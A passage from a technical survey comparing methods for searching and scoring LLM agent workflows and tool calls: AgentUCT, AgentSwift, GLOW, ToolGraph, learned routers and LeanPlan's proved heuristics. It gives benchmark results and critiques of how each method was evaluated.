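| Only the first unpaid step (NextC) | 68.22% | 1.96 |
| Whole forecast fixed, cache ignored | 67.36% | 2.67 |

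The full forecast has the highest average, though it ties with each of the others on at least one seed. The version that samples later steps uniformly should forecast more accurately, because the search itself fills in those steps uniformly at random, but it scores 1.17 points lower. This casts doubt on whether accurate prices produce AgentUCT's lead. The experiments don't compare the forecasts with the real bills.

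AgentUCT's searches used 32.8 million weighted tokens on average, including the last evaluation, which ran over the limit. Validation, which falls outside the search budget, used another 26.2 million, or 80% as many. It raised the score by a third of a point over the 69.24% obtained by returning the workflow with the best training score. Search and validation together used as many weighted tokens as answering about 4,400 questions with the finished workflow. Li and colleagues also computed a score that subtracts this total token use from quality. On that measure AgentUCT still beat plain UCT, but NextC scored slightly higher than both because it used fewer tokens on validation.

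### Generated programs on GSM8K

In the second experiment, a model writes and edits whole programs in the AFlow framework instead of choosing from a fixed set of steps. The programs solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K. AgentUCT, plain UCT and AFlow's own selection rule used the same editor, small model and tests. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation over five seeds, with budgets in ordinary tokens.

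| Method | 6.4 million | 12.8 million | 19.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentUCT | 93.07% ± 1.52 | 93.00% ± 1.49 | 93.07% ± 1.48 |
| Plain UCT | 92.60% ± 1.09 | 92.60% ± 0.86 | 92.67% ± 0.78 |
| AFlow | 91.60% ± 1.95 | 92.93% ± 1.26 | 93.07% ± 1.40 |

AgentUCT led AFlow by 1.47 points at the smallest budget and tied it at the largest. The lead at the smallest budget comes almost entirely from one seed, where AgentUCT scored 95.33% and AFlow 88.33%. Over the other four seeds, AgentUCT's average lead was less than 0.1 points. AFlow also overtook plain UCT as the budget grew.

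Evaluations were cheaper here, so the search trees grew larger. A full AgentUCT search completed 97 evaluations on average, compared with 84 for plain UCT and 94 for AFlow. In one AgentUCT run, 183 of 290 choices were below the root, and the price term changed 250 of the 290. AgentUCT still finished only 0.40 points ahead of plain UCT, and that difference had a standard deviation of 0.80 across seeds. There was little room to improve because a single prompt already answers over 91% of the questions correctly.

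The price weight may be too high for generated programs. An early GSM8K run, which Li and colleagues excluded from the results, used up its limit of 256 proposed edits before it reached the smallest budget. In that run, AgentUCT had to choose between editing a program with a predicted use of 249,000 tokens and one with 1.38 million. Typical use, C, was only about 151,000 tokens, so the price terms were 3.3 and 18.3. Scores between 0 and 1 and a bonus of around 2 can't make up a gap of 15 points, so the second program had almost no chance of being chosen unless its predicted token use fell. AgentUCT edited the first program, and the result scored zero.

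With a finite menu of steps, the price terms eventually reach 0 because the search will have paid for every step. A model that writes programs can keep adding new steps, so the prices may never reach 0, and the regret bound does not apply. With one of the five seeds, AgentUCT used more than 19 million tokens and returned its starting program, which scored 91.33%.

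## AgentSwift: predicting a workflow's score instead of running it

AgentUCT weighs the price of each complete evaluation, but it has to run a workflow to learn its score. AgentSwift generates many more designs than it runs. A trained value model predicts each design's score from the design and a description of the task, and AgentSwift runs only the most promising ones. Li, Li and colleagues described the system in *AgentSwift* in June 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They point out that one complete evaluation of a simple GPT-4o agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, costs about $60.

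### Four parts of a design

Unlike AFlow's workflows, a design in AgentSwift has four parts that the search can swap separately.

- The workflow is a set of model calls and the order in which they run. Each call has its own model, prompt, temperature and output format.
- Memory stores and retrieves past experience. It has a prompt, a temperature and a storage system such as a vector database.
- Tool use has a prompt, a temperature and a set of tools.
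- Planning has a prompt and a temperature for breaking a task into smaller ones.

A parcel assistant might draft an answer and then check it (workflow), look up similar past inquiries (memory), choose between the order database and the customer's email (tool use), and split "where is my order and can I return it?" into two questions (planning).

### Choosing which designs to learn from

The value model is trained on designs with real scores, and getting each score takes a complete evaluation. Li and colleagues chose the designs in two stages.

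The first stage uses a covering array, a list of designs in which every option for one part appears at least once with every option for each other part. With five options per part there are 625 possible designs, but 25 are enough to cover all the pairs. The list can still miss effects that depend on three parts together.

The second stage fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives each untested design an expected score μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is large when the design has little in common with the tested ones. Half of each new batch goes to designs with the highest μ + κσ, where κ is a constant, and the other half to designs with the highest −μ + κσ. Suppose κ = 1 and three designs have expected scores of 0.70 ± 0.02, 0.55 ± 0.20 and 0.30 ± 0.05. The first rule selects the second design (0.75), because it might be very good. The second rule selects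 the third design (−0.25), because it is probably bad. AgentSwift needs bad examples too, because its search uses predicted scores mainly to reject bad designs.

Li and colleagues stopped at 220 labeled examples and split them 8:1:1, leaving 176 for training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, using small added modules called adapters, to minimize the squared difference between predicted and real scores.

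### One round of the search

The search starts from a pool of hand-designed agents with known scores. Each round has four phases.

1. Selection: AgentSwift draws a parent design at random, using AFlow's formula with one change. In place of the score s, it uses (1 − β)s + βu, where u is the difference between the design's predicted and real scores, and β is 0.4.
2. Expansion: a language model proposes several versions of the parent with one part replaced from the pool (recombination). The value model picks the best, and a language model writes several new versions of one of its parts (mutation). The value model picks again, and a language model makes small fixes based on failed tasks (refinement). The value model then picks the final design.
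3. Evaluation: AgentSwift runs that one design on the real tasks and records s and u.
4. Backpropagation: the new design joins the pool, and each of its ancestors gets one more visit.

The term u, which Li and colleagues call the model's uncertainty, is the absolute error of a past prediction. It is known only after the design has run, and it is the same whether the model guessed too high or too low. Suppose one design scored 0.70 with an error of 0.02 and another scored 0.62 with an error of 0.20. Their combined values are 0.428 and 0.452, so the lower-scoring design ranks first. The effect on the draw is small, though. If the pool held only these two designs, the default settings would give them 49% and 51% chances of being drawn.

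As in AFlow, the selection formula doesn't use visit counts, so this is a loose version of MCTS. Most of the choosing happens during expansion. If each of its three steps produces five candidates, the model scores 15 designs for every one that runs.

### Results on seven benchmarks

All agents in the main comparison used GPT-4o mini, and each search method could evaluate up to 60 designs. The baselines included AgentSquare, which combines planning, memory and tool modules within a fixed workflow, and MaAS, which picks a workflow for each question. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three runs.

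| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | AFlow | Best rival search | AgentSwift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 43.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| M3ToolEval (multi-step tool use) | 48.8 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 63.4 |
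| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 52.3 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| PDDL (strategy games) | 47.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 61.4 |

The 8.34% gain that AgentSwift reports is its average relative improvement over the best competing method on each benchmark. The average absolute improvement is 4.9 points.

This table doesn't show how much the value model contributes, because AgentSwift also searches a wider range of designs than AFlow does. A test on ALFWorld isolates the model better. Li and colleagues replaced it with predictions from GPT-4o, which had seen some scored examples, and then with real evaluations of every candidate. Scores rose more slowly with GPT-4o and slowest with real evaluations, which used up much of the 60-design budget on poor designs. Removing the uncertainty term also slowed the search, but changing its weight β from 0.2 to 0.5 had little effect on the final score, which stayed between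 78.5 and 80.6 with no clear trend.

### How accurate the predictions are

| Predictor | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSwift's model (Mistral 7B) | 0.053 | 0.90 |
| AgentSwift's model (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with scored examples | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.207 | 0.06 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the predictions put the designs in the right order, and 0 means no relation. The 0.90 is impressive for so few training examples, but an 8:1:1 split leaves only 22 designs for the test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.96. The figures also cover all the benchmarks together. Some benchmarks are much easier than others, so a model can get many pairs in the right order just by learning which benchmarks are easy. That doesn't help a search, which compares designs on a single benchmark.

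The average error of about 5 points is also as large as AgentSwift's average lead over the best competing method. Predictions this accurate are good enough to rule out a design that would score 30, but not to choose reliably between designs that would score 60 and 63.

### When the training data pays for itself

The 60-design limit doesn't include the 220 labeled examples, so one AgentSwift search takes 280 complete evaluations, compared with 60 for AFlow. At $60 per evaluation, AgentSwift costs $16,800 and AFlow costs $3,600. Evaluations with GPT-4o mini cost much less, but the ratio is the same.

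The labels can pay for themselves if later searches reuse the model. Suppose AgentSwift matches a rival's final score after r evaluations, while the rival needs all 60. Each search then saves 60 − r evaluations, and the number of searches needed to recover the labels is

n = 220 / (60 − r)

| Evaluations AgentSwift needs (r) | Searches to break even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 |
| 40 | 11 |
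| 50 | 22 |

If the 220 labels are used for all seven benchmarks, running one search on each breaks even when r is 28 or less. A team with a single task should probably not train a value model to save money, because even with r = 0 it would use 160 more evaluations than it saved.

The model saves many more evaluations if the alternative is to run every candidate. With 15 candidates per round, it avoids 14 evaluations each time, enough to offset the 220 labels in 16 rounds. But AFlow writes only one new design per round.

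AgentSwift also found better designs than its rivals did, which is a reason to train a value model beyond saving evaluations. Li and colleagues say that all the rivals had leveled off by 60 designs, so testing more designs might not have closed the gap. It would be useful to compare AgentSwift's final design with the best of the 220 labeled designs, which the team has already evaluated.

### What happens when the model is wrong

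When the model overrates a bad design, AgentSwift runs it and discovers the error after one wasted evaluation. It never runs a good design that the model underrates, so that error goes undetected.

The search always takes the highest prediction, so it picks overrated designs more often than the average error suggests. Suppose ten candidates would all score 0.60, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average size of 0.053. The highest of the ten predictions would average about 0.70. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates. With 900 candidates, which is 15 per round for 60 rounds, the highest prediction would average about 0.81.

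The filter is still useful when the candidates differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 (3 points), picking the highest of ten predictions gives a design about 2 points better than the average candidate. Perfect predictions would give one 4.6 points better.

Systematic errors do more damage. If the model overrates every design that takes a vote among five drafts, for example, the expansion phase will keep selecting voting designs. The real evaluations will show low scores, but the published procedure doesn't retrain the model on them. The uncertainty term even makes the search more likely to return to these designs, because the model's errors on them are large. New designs are also harder to score accurately than the 22 held-out ones, since mutation writes parts that weren't in the training data.

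AgentSwift returns the design with the best real score, so a high prediction alone isn't enough for a design to be chosen. As with AFlow's templates, though, part of that best score is probably luck.

### A small average error can hide a useless ranking

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* that average error can be misleading. They asked the language model that writes AFlow's edits to also predict each workflow's score. Its average error was 0.051, as small as that of AgentSwift's model, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real scores. The predictions were near the typical score and were almost no help in telling which workflow was better.

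Their system, SCALE, runs a few rounds of AFlow with full evaluation and then switches to predictions, which it corrects by running each new workflow on 1 to 3% of the validation tasks. The correlation rose to 0.52. On six benchmarks, SCALE used 54 to 83% fewer tokens than AFlow and scored 0.61 points lower on average. Without the correction, it scored about 12 points lower than AFlow on DROP and 7 points lower on MATH. HumanEval has only 33 validation tasks, so a 3% sample is a single task.

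A search only needs to rank workflows correctly, so a value model can also learn from comparisons. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) trains its predictor on which of two workflows is better instead of on their scores.

### New tasks and other base models

Li and colleagues tested the value model on M3ToolEval after training it on other tasks. With 30 labeled examples from the new benchmark, its error came close to that of a model trained on the full dataset. But its rank correlation was only 0.45, and its predictions were barely more accurate than predicting the average score for every design. GPT-4o, given scored examples, had a rank correlation of 0.27.

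If every new task needs the 30 extra labels and r is 20, each search saves only 10 evaluations, so the original 220 labels break even after 22 searches instead of 6.

The finished designs transferred better than the model that predicts their scores. Li and colleagues searched with GPT-4o mini and then ran the resulting ALFWorld agent on two stronger models. It scored 85.1 with GPT-4o and 84.3 with DeepSeek-V3, while the best rival designs scored 76.1 and 76.9. All of these models date from 2024. The predictor's training labels describe how well designs worked with a particular base model, so a team that changes base models may need new labels.

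### GLOW: predicting success one task at a time

AgentSwift's model predicts a design's average score, while *GLOW* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a workflow will solve one particular task. It combines two descriptions of the workflow. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between steps, captures the structure. A small language model, fine-tuned on questions such as which step must run first, captures what the prompts ask for.

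GLOW was trained on FLORA-Bench, which has about 580,000 records of whether one of 1,497 workflows solved a task. It predicted the outcome correctly in 64 to 87% of cases, depending on the domain. On average, it was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the strongest earlier predictor. The test may be easier than a real search because Guan and colleagues split the records at random, which probably put many of the same workflows in both the training and test sets.

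Replacing real evaluation with GLOW inside AFlow cut search time by 98.7% and lowered the final workflow's success rate by 0.031, averaged over three datasets.

| Replacement for real evaluation in AFlow | Loss in success rate |
|---|---|
| GLOW | 0.031 |
| Agentic Predictor, an earlier model | 0.050 |
| Simple graph neural network | 0.073 |
| Random scores | 0.217 |

The time saving doesn't include the workflow runs needed to collect the training records. The two coding sets alone have about 38,000 records, each from at least one run. An AFlow search on HumanEval takes about 3,300 runs, so a team that had to collect such records itself would need about 12 searches to make up for those runs.

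This test uses GLOW without real evaluations, so overrated workflows go undetected. Running the five best-rated workflows with AFlow's settings would help detect them, and would take 825 runs on HumanEval, only a quarter of a full search. Choosing the wrong one of the five may not lower the score much, though. When Wang and colleagues tested AFlow's five best workflows, their average score was half a point below the top one's on DROP and three points below it on MATH.

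## ToolGraph: computing the value of the next tool call from a dependency graph

AgentSwift and GLOW learn from records of past workflow runs to predict how well a whole workflow will do. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents*, published in 2026 by researchers at Amazon and Princeton, describes a method that predicts only the value of the next tool call and needs no such records. Before each step, ToolGraph scores the agent's candidate tool calls by how far each should advance the task, using a tool graph that the researchers build once and reuse for every task.

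Researchers call such a score a Q-value. Here Q(s, a, g) is an estimate, made before the call runs, of the value of making call a in state s with goal g. This differs from the UCT formula, where Q was the average result of trying an action several times.

### Building the graph

A link from tool A to tool B means that A's output can supply something B needs. One of the two methods for proposing links, parameter matching, compares the tools' declared fields, so a tool that returns an order number gets a link to every tool that requires one. Parameter matching takes almost no compute but works only for tools with clearly declared fields.

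The second method tests dependencies by running the tools. A language model guesses that tool B depends on tool A and writes a test query. The system runs the query once with A before B and once without A, and another model judges how much A helped. The system uses this evidence to give each link a weight between 0 and 1, then drops weak links. The graph for the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench has 146 tools and 1,303 links, and 1,041 of the links come from these probes alone. ParaAgent's links came from models reading tool descriptions, which is less reliable. ToolGraph cites a test in which models given only the documentation classified 42 to 70% of dependencies correctly.

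The judge used in probing is a model, so a link's weight is evidence of a dependency but doesn't prove it. Tools with irreversible effects are also harder to probe.

### The simplification behind the first scorer

The first scorer uses dynamic programming, which computes the value of each subproblem once and reuses it. It reduces the agent's situation to the set of named data the agent holds, such as an order number or a tracking number. The agent can make a call when it holds all the data the call needs, and a successful call adds its outputs to the set.

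ToolGraph simplifies the problem by assuming that calls only add data, so nothing expires and no call undoes another. Planning researchers call this a delete-free relaxation. Because the set of data can only grow, the problem stays small enough for the program to list every set the agent could reach and give each one a value. However, the assumption also makes some impossible plans look possible. For example, after the assistant cancels an order, it still has the order number, so the scorer still treats changing the delivery address as an available action.

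On its own, this relaxation underestimates the distance to the goal, as airline distance does, and A* can safely use an underestimate. ToolGraph then multiplies in estimated success rates and lowers values that rest on weak links, so the distance those values imply could be an overestimate. The paper uses "admissibility" for filtering out calls the agent can't validly make, such as tracking a parcel without a tracking number, not in the A* sense.

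### A three-tool example

For a set of data e and a call a, the scorer computes

Q(e, a) = γ · [ p · V(e with a's outputs) + (1 − p) · V(e) ]

V(e) is the value of the best call available with e, p is the estimated chance that the call succeeds, and γ = 0.95 makes longer routes worth slightly less. The goal is a tool, and a set that contains everything it needs has value 1. A set from which no call is possible has value −1. The scorer sets p to the highest weight among the links into the tool being called, or to 0.5 if there are none. It then multiplies positive values by 1 − 0.3 · (1 − c), where c is the average weight of those links.

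Suppose the parcel assistant has three tools. `find_order` takes the customer's email address, which is in the conversation, and returns an order number. `get_shipment` takes the order number and returns a tracking number. `track_parcel` takes the tracking number and is the goal tool. The link from `find_order` to `get_shipment` has a weight of 0.9.

With the order number in hand, the best call is `get_shipment`, so

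V = 0.97 × 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V)

which gives V = 0.914. The term 0.1 × V covers a failed call, which leaves the agent where it was. One step earlier, with only the email address, the best call is `find_order`:

V = 0.85 × 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.914 + 0.5 × V)

This gives 0.62. The value is much lower mainly because `find_order` has no incoming links and gets the default of 0.5, not because the tool is unreliable. Using link weights as success rates is questionable, since a weight measures the strength of the evidence for a dependency, not how often the tool works.

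The assistant now has the order number and considers five options.

| Candidate | Value |
|---|---|
| `get_shipment` with the right order number | 0.914 |
| `get_shipment` with another customer's order number | 0.914 |
| Ask the customer a question | 0.95 × 0.914 = 0.87 |
| `find_order` again | 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.914 = 0.74 |
| `track_parcel` without a tracking number | not allowed, ranked last |

The tools are in the right order, but the first two rows tie because the scorer takes into account that the agent has an order number but doesn't check which one the call contains.

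### The other two scorers

The second scorer is a graph neural network, which describes each tool partly by its neighbors in the graph. It learns to reproduce the dynamic programming values, so it needs no examples of solved tasks. Once trained, it scores a call in one quick pass instead of solving the equations again at every decision.

The third scorer is a language model. Its input is the conversation, earlier results, the company's policy, the arguments of each candidate call, the relevant part of the graph and the dynamic programming value. It rates each candidate five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and ToolGraph averages the ratings.

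With all three scorers, the agent proposes four candidates, and another model call turns the scores and the graph evidence into written advice. The agent may ignore this advice when it makes the final decision.

### Results

The researchers tested the scorers on two benchmarks. ToolComp questions require several of its 11 tools. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents ran on Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2, and the table shows success rates averaged across the three models.

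| Method | ToolComp | τ²-Bench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.5% | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| Reflexion (the agent revises after written feedback) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Tools ranked by similarity to the request, no graph | 65.8% | 56.0% | 60.9% |
| Graph ranked by relevance | 66.1% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Dynamic programming | 67.0% | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Graph neural network | 65.2% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
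| Language model scorer | 73.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |

The fourth row uses personalized PageRank, which starts from the tools that match the request and spreads relevance along the links. It is the key comparison because it uses the same graph but doesn't add up values over several steps. The language model scorer beat PageRank by 5.6 to 16 points with every model on both benchmarks.

Advice based on similarity ranking lowered the mean by 2.7 points. Every agent could already see the full list of tools, so a ranked list made the prompt longer without adding options.

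### Why the structural scorers lost

Dynamic programming and the neural network use only the types of tools and data, so they can't detect a call to the right tool with the wrong order number, which is a serious error in customer service. PageRank can't detect such errors either. This limitation explains why all three scorers fall well short of the language model, but not why dynamic programming and the neural network did worse than PageRank.

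The researchers attribute that gap to a preference for calls that unlock many other tools. Suppose a fourth tool returned the customer's entire profile, including orders, address and payment method. It would help the agent reach a tracking request, a refund or an address change, so it would score well whatever the customer wanted. Adding up values over several steps strengthens the preference. The results fit this explanation, since dynamic programming matched PageRank on ToolComp's 11 tools and did worse on τ²-Bench's larger tool sets. But the researchers didn't measure the preference directly.

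The goal definition may also contribute. A set has a value of 1 as soon as the refund tool can run, even if company policy forbids the refund. Only the language model scorer receives the policy as input.

### How much of the gain comes from the graph

The experiment does not test the language model scorer without the graph. The researchers use similarity ranking as a stand-in, on what they call the "untested assumption" that a scorer without graph evidence would add little to similarity ranking.

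Results from another setting make that assumption doubtful. In *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026), a web agent proposes three actions at each step and a second model chooses one, with no graph. A Qwen2.5-VL 7B agent solved 38.8% of tasks on its own and 54.3% when GPT-4.1 chose among its proposals.

ToolGraph's own tests on τ²-Bench also suggest that most of its 8.3-point lead over PageRank could come from a model that reads the situation and compares options. Cutting the part of the graph that the scorer reads from about 160 links to 7 lowered success by only 1.4 points, from 65.8% to 64.4%. Having the agent propose four candidates instead of one raised it by 5.3 points. The scorer with 7 links still received the dynamic programming value, though, so it still had some information from the graph.

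The scorer was also always Gemma 4 31B, which is stronger than the smallest agent it was used with. On τ²-Bench it raised Ministral 3 8B's score by 13 points, Gemma's by 6 and DeepSeek's by 8. The gains for the two larger models show that the improvement doesn't come only from a strong model helping a weak one.

All the scores come from a single random seed. When the researchers repeated one configuration, its average changed by 0.6 points and individual models' scores by up to 2.5. Some τ²-Bench scores, such as 66.5% and 50.4%, can't come from one run on 100 pass-or-fail tasks, so the description of the setup must be incomplete. The researchers can't release their code or graphs, which makes this hard to check.

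The ToolGraph evaluation also has no search baseline. Search needs an environment that it can reset between branches, and the pilot runs didn't finish within the budget. We therefore don't know whether ToolGraph beats ToolTree or LATS. One practical advantage over searches that execute their branches is that a ToolGraph agent makes only one real call per step and never has to undo any.

### Token costs

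With four candidates, the language model scorer produces 20 ratings per decision. The candidates and the written advice bring the total to 25 generated texts, or nearly 140 over a typical τ²-Bench task of five or six decisions.

| Candidates per decision | Success on τ²-Bench | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (advice only) | 61.1% | 67,700 |
| 4 | 66.4% | 155,200 |
| 8 | 64.7% | 271,800 |

The token counts are estimates. Going from one candidate to four takes about 1.65 million tokens for each additional task solved. Going to eight takes more tokens and solves fewer tasks.

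Building the τ²-Bench graph took 8,256 model calls and 8.8 million tokens, as much as running about 57 tasks with four candidates. This adds 88,000 tokens per task over the 100 test tasks, but would add only 880 per task over 10,000. The overhead therefore matters only to a company that has few requests or changes its tools often.

### Values learned from experience

ToolGraph computes its values from descriptions of tools and probes. More commonly, a model learns these values from an agent's own attempts, and it can learn from details unavailable to the structural scorers.

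*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) introduces Self-Taught Lookahead, a method for training a value model without any record of which attempts succeeded.

1. At a state s, the agent proposes several actions and tries them to see which states they lead to.
2. The current value model scores each new state.
3. The training target for s is the highest of these scores times a discount factor.
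4. The value model learns to write out the best action, the state it leads to and the reason that state is good, and then to give the target score.

The trained model predicts one step ahead, without taking it, before scoring a state. The target has the same form as the dynamic programming formula but uses observed next states instead of a graph. However, a model assigns the scores in step 2, so training can pass on that model's errors.

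Mendes and Ritter trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks. On 500 new tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 26.4% of the time when the untrained Llama model chose among its proposed actions, 36.6% when the trained one did, and 40.6% when GPT-4o did. These rates are generous because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The trained model visited about half as many pages as LATS and cost 23 times less, including training. It can also estimate a state's value without buying anything, whereas LATS gets its reward only by clicking the "buy" button. A second round of training didn't help on WebShop because the model couldn't simulate more than one step ahead on real pages.

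In Best-of-Q, Biré and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict which actions lead to success, using 9,000 to 17,000 recorded attempts per agent, both successful and failed. The agent proposes three actions and takes the one the network scores highest. On live websites, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 82.4% to 88.8% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 38.8% to 55.7%. The Qwen result was slightly higher than when GPT-4.1 chose among the proposals.

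The network can only choose among the actions that the agent proposes. Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the Qwen agent always failed, using GPT-4.1's successful attempt as the reference for the right actions. In half the steps, Qwen didn't propose the right action. When it did, the network picked it only 27% of the time, worse than a random choice among three. One task with one accepted solution is thin evidence, but it suggests that the network has trouble with long forms.

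ToolGraph names *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) as the closest published work. It trains a small network on past attempts to predict how likely an agent is to reach a given outcome. At each step, GPT-4 describes two good and two bad outcomes its plan could have, receives the network's probability for each, and may revise the plan. On WebShop, the method solved 48% of tasks, the same as Agent Q, which uses tree search, and took about 5 seconds per decision, compared with 46 for Agent Q. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

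When Hong and colleagues replaced the four outcomes with a single number for the chance of success, the result fell to 27%, the same as a plain ReAct agent. Best-of-Q gained from such a number, perhaps because it just takes the top-scoring action, while GPT-4 had to work out what a low score meant and how to fix the plan. ToolGraph's written advice should help with this because it gives the agent reasons as well as scores.

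### Learned routers

BiRouter and GraphPlanner choose the next agent instead of the next tool. An agent here is a language model with a role, such as solving equations or checking an answer.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, present BiRouter as a learned relative of A*. They argue that A*'s fixed heuristic suits changing environments badly and that MCTS spends too much on simulation. In BiRouter, each agent passes the task to the next by comparing two learned scores:

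score = credit × [ 0.3 × importance + 0.7 × fit ]

Importance estimates how much an agent matters for the whole task, and fit estimates how well the agent continues from the current point. Yang, Qu and colleagues compare importance to h(n) and fit to g(n). Credit is the agent's reputation.

The comparison with A* is loose. The fit score's training target is 1 for the agent that should come next, 1/2 for the one after it and 1/3 for the one after that, so it measures how soon an agent will be useful, not the path cost so far. BiRouter is a well-informed greedy rule that keeps no open list, so it can't return to an earlier branch when the current one turns out badly. With GPT-4o mini it averaged 91.7% over six benchmarks of knowledge, math and code, 6.9 points more than a single agent.

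At each step, GraphPlanner (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) picks a role (planner, executor or summarizer) and a language model to fill it. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer minus a penalty for the cost of each call. It uses a graph of past queries, responses and costs to help make each choice.

GraphPlanner answered 63.6% of questions correctly across five areas, against 54.3% for the best competing router, RouterDC. RouterDC makes one call per question, while GraphPlanner makes 8.1 on average and costs more than four times as much. The paper highlights a reduction in "GPU cost" from 186 GiB to 1 GiB, but this refers to computing resources for training and doesn't make the answers cheaper.

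### Tests under change

| System | What changed in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGraph | Nothing, the graph stayed frozen | not tested |
| Self-Taught Lookahead | New tasks in the same shop | 36.6%, up from 26.4% untrained |
| Best-of-Q | Five or eight proposals instead of three | 53.9% and 54.5%, down from 55.7% |
| BiRouter | As many bad agents added as there were good ones | 92.4% on GSM8K, down from 94.1% |
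| BiRouter | Each agent could reach only three others | 92.0% on GSM8K, down from 94.1% |
| GraphPlanner | New kinds of tasks | 78%, best competitor 58% |

Feng and colleagues also added language models that GraphPlanner hadn't seen in training, and it still outperformed two other routers. Only BiRouter was tested with anything like a failing tool, since some of its agents were told to give wrong answers.

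The two learned scores did little to protect BiRouter. With every agent's credit fixed at 1, the same attack cut accuracy on GSM8K from 92.3% to 84.8%. BiRouter therefore adapts through reputation, a running record that a language model updates after each task. If an agent starts failing halfway through a task, its reputation doesn't change until the task ends, whereas the Self-Healing Router changes its path immediately.

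When a tool has failed during a task and not yet succeeded, ToolGraph sets its p to 0, so the dynamic programming values favor other routes. The paper doesn't test this rule separately. Adding a tool to the τ²-Bench graph takes an estimated 84 model calls and 89,000 tokens, about 1% of a full rebuild, and deleting one takes an estimated 7 calls.

None of the tests in the table changed a price. ToolGraph's formula doesn't include prices, so it would give a tool the same value even if the tool became ten times as expensive. GraphPlanner's network takes each model's cost as an input and might respond to a new price without retraining, but Feng and colleagues don't report testing this.

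## LeanPlan: heuristics written by language models and proved never to overestimate

ToolGraph's scores and the values that Mendes and Ritter trained for web agents can both overestimate a state's distance from the goal. If A* uses such a value as h, it may miss the best path. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that when A* may reopen states, the cost of the path it returns exceeds that of the best path by at most the largest overestimate on the best path.

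Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained neural networks with a loss function that penalizes overestimates. On simplified versions of Rubik's Cube, the networks still overestimated in about one state in a million. This low rate doesn't guarantee that they won't overestimate in states nobody has checked.

In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the heuristic as a program, along with a proof that it never overestimates. Lean, the language that Li and colleagues used to check AgentUCT's regret bound, then verifies every step of the proof.

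### From a set of rules to a proved heuristic

LeanPlan works on formal planning problems, where a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) states what each action requires and changes. A domain is a family of tasks with the same rules. In a lift domain, for example, every task involves carrying passengers between floors, but each has its own floors and passengers. LeanPlan develops one heuristic per domain.

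1. A fixed program translates the domain's actions into Lean.
2. A coding agent (GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments) reads the translation and some training tasks. It writes the heuristic, the proof and a "certificate", a list of checks that a task must pass for the proof to apply.
3. The agent runs the planner on the training tasks and revises its work until it finds no further improvement.
4. A separate program rebuilds everything and rejects any proof that skips a step or adds an axiom. The heuristic must also solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading planner for lowest-cost plans, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks both solve.

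The heuristic h = 0 never overestimates, so without the comparison with Scorpion, the agent could submit a correct proof for a useless heuristic.

The certificate covers facts that PDDL doesn't enforce, for example that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. One of these checks exposed an error in a public benchmark, where a task listed a tile as clear while a robot stood on it.

Developing a heuristic took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. A* can then use it on new tasks without any model calls.

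### The lift heuristic and its proof

For the lift, the agent's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, leaving out the one it is on. A waiting passenger has to board and later leave, which takes two actions. A passenger on board only has to leave.

Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3. Every action costs 1.

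| After this action | W | R | F | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Move to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Move to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here h is exact. If a second passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2, h starts at 6, but the best plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one floor twice and F counts that floor only once.

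The proof has to establish two facts for every state the planner can reach:

- h = 0 at every goal.
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′.

The second fact is the consistency condition from the first section. Together, the two facts are enough to prove that h never overestimates. Each action can lower h by at most the action's cost, and h has to reach 0 at the goal, so h can't start higher than the cost of the whole plan.

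A lift move reaches at most one needed floor, so it lowers F by at most 1. Boarding lowers a passenger's count from 2 to 1, and leaving lowers it from 1 to 0. Neither changes F, because both happen on the current floor, which F excludes. So no action lowers h by more than 1.

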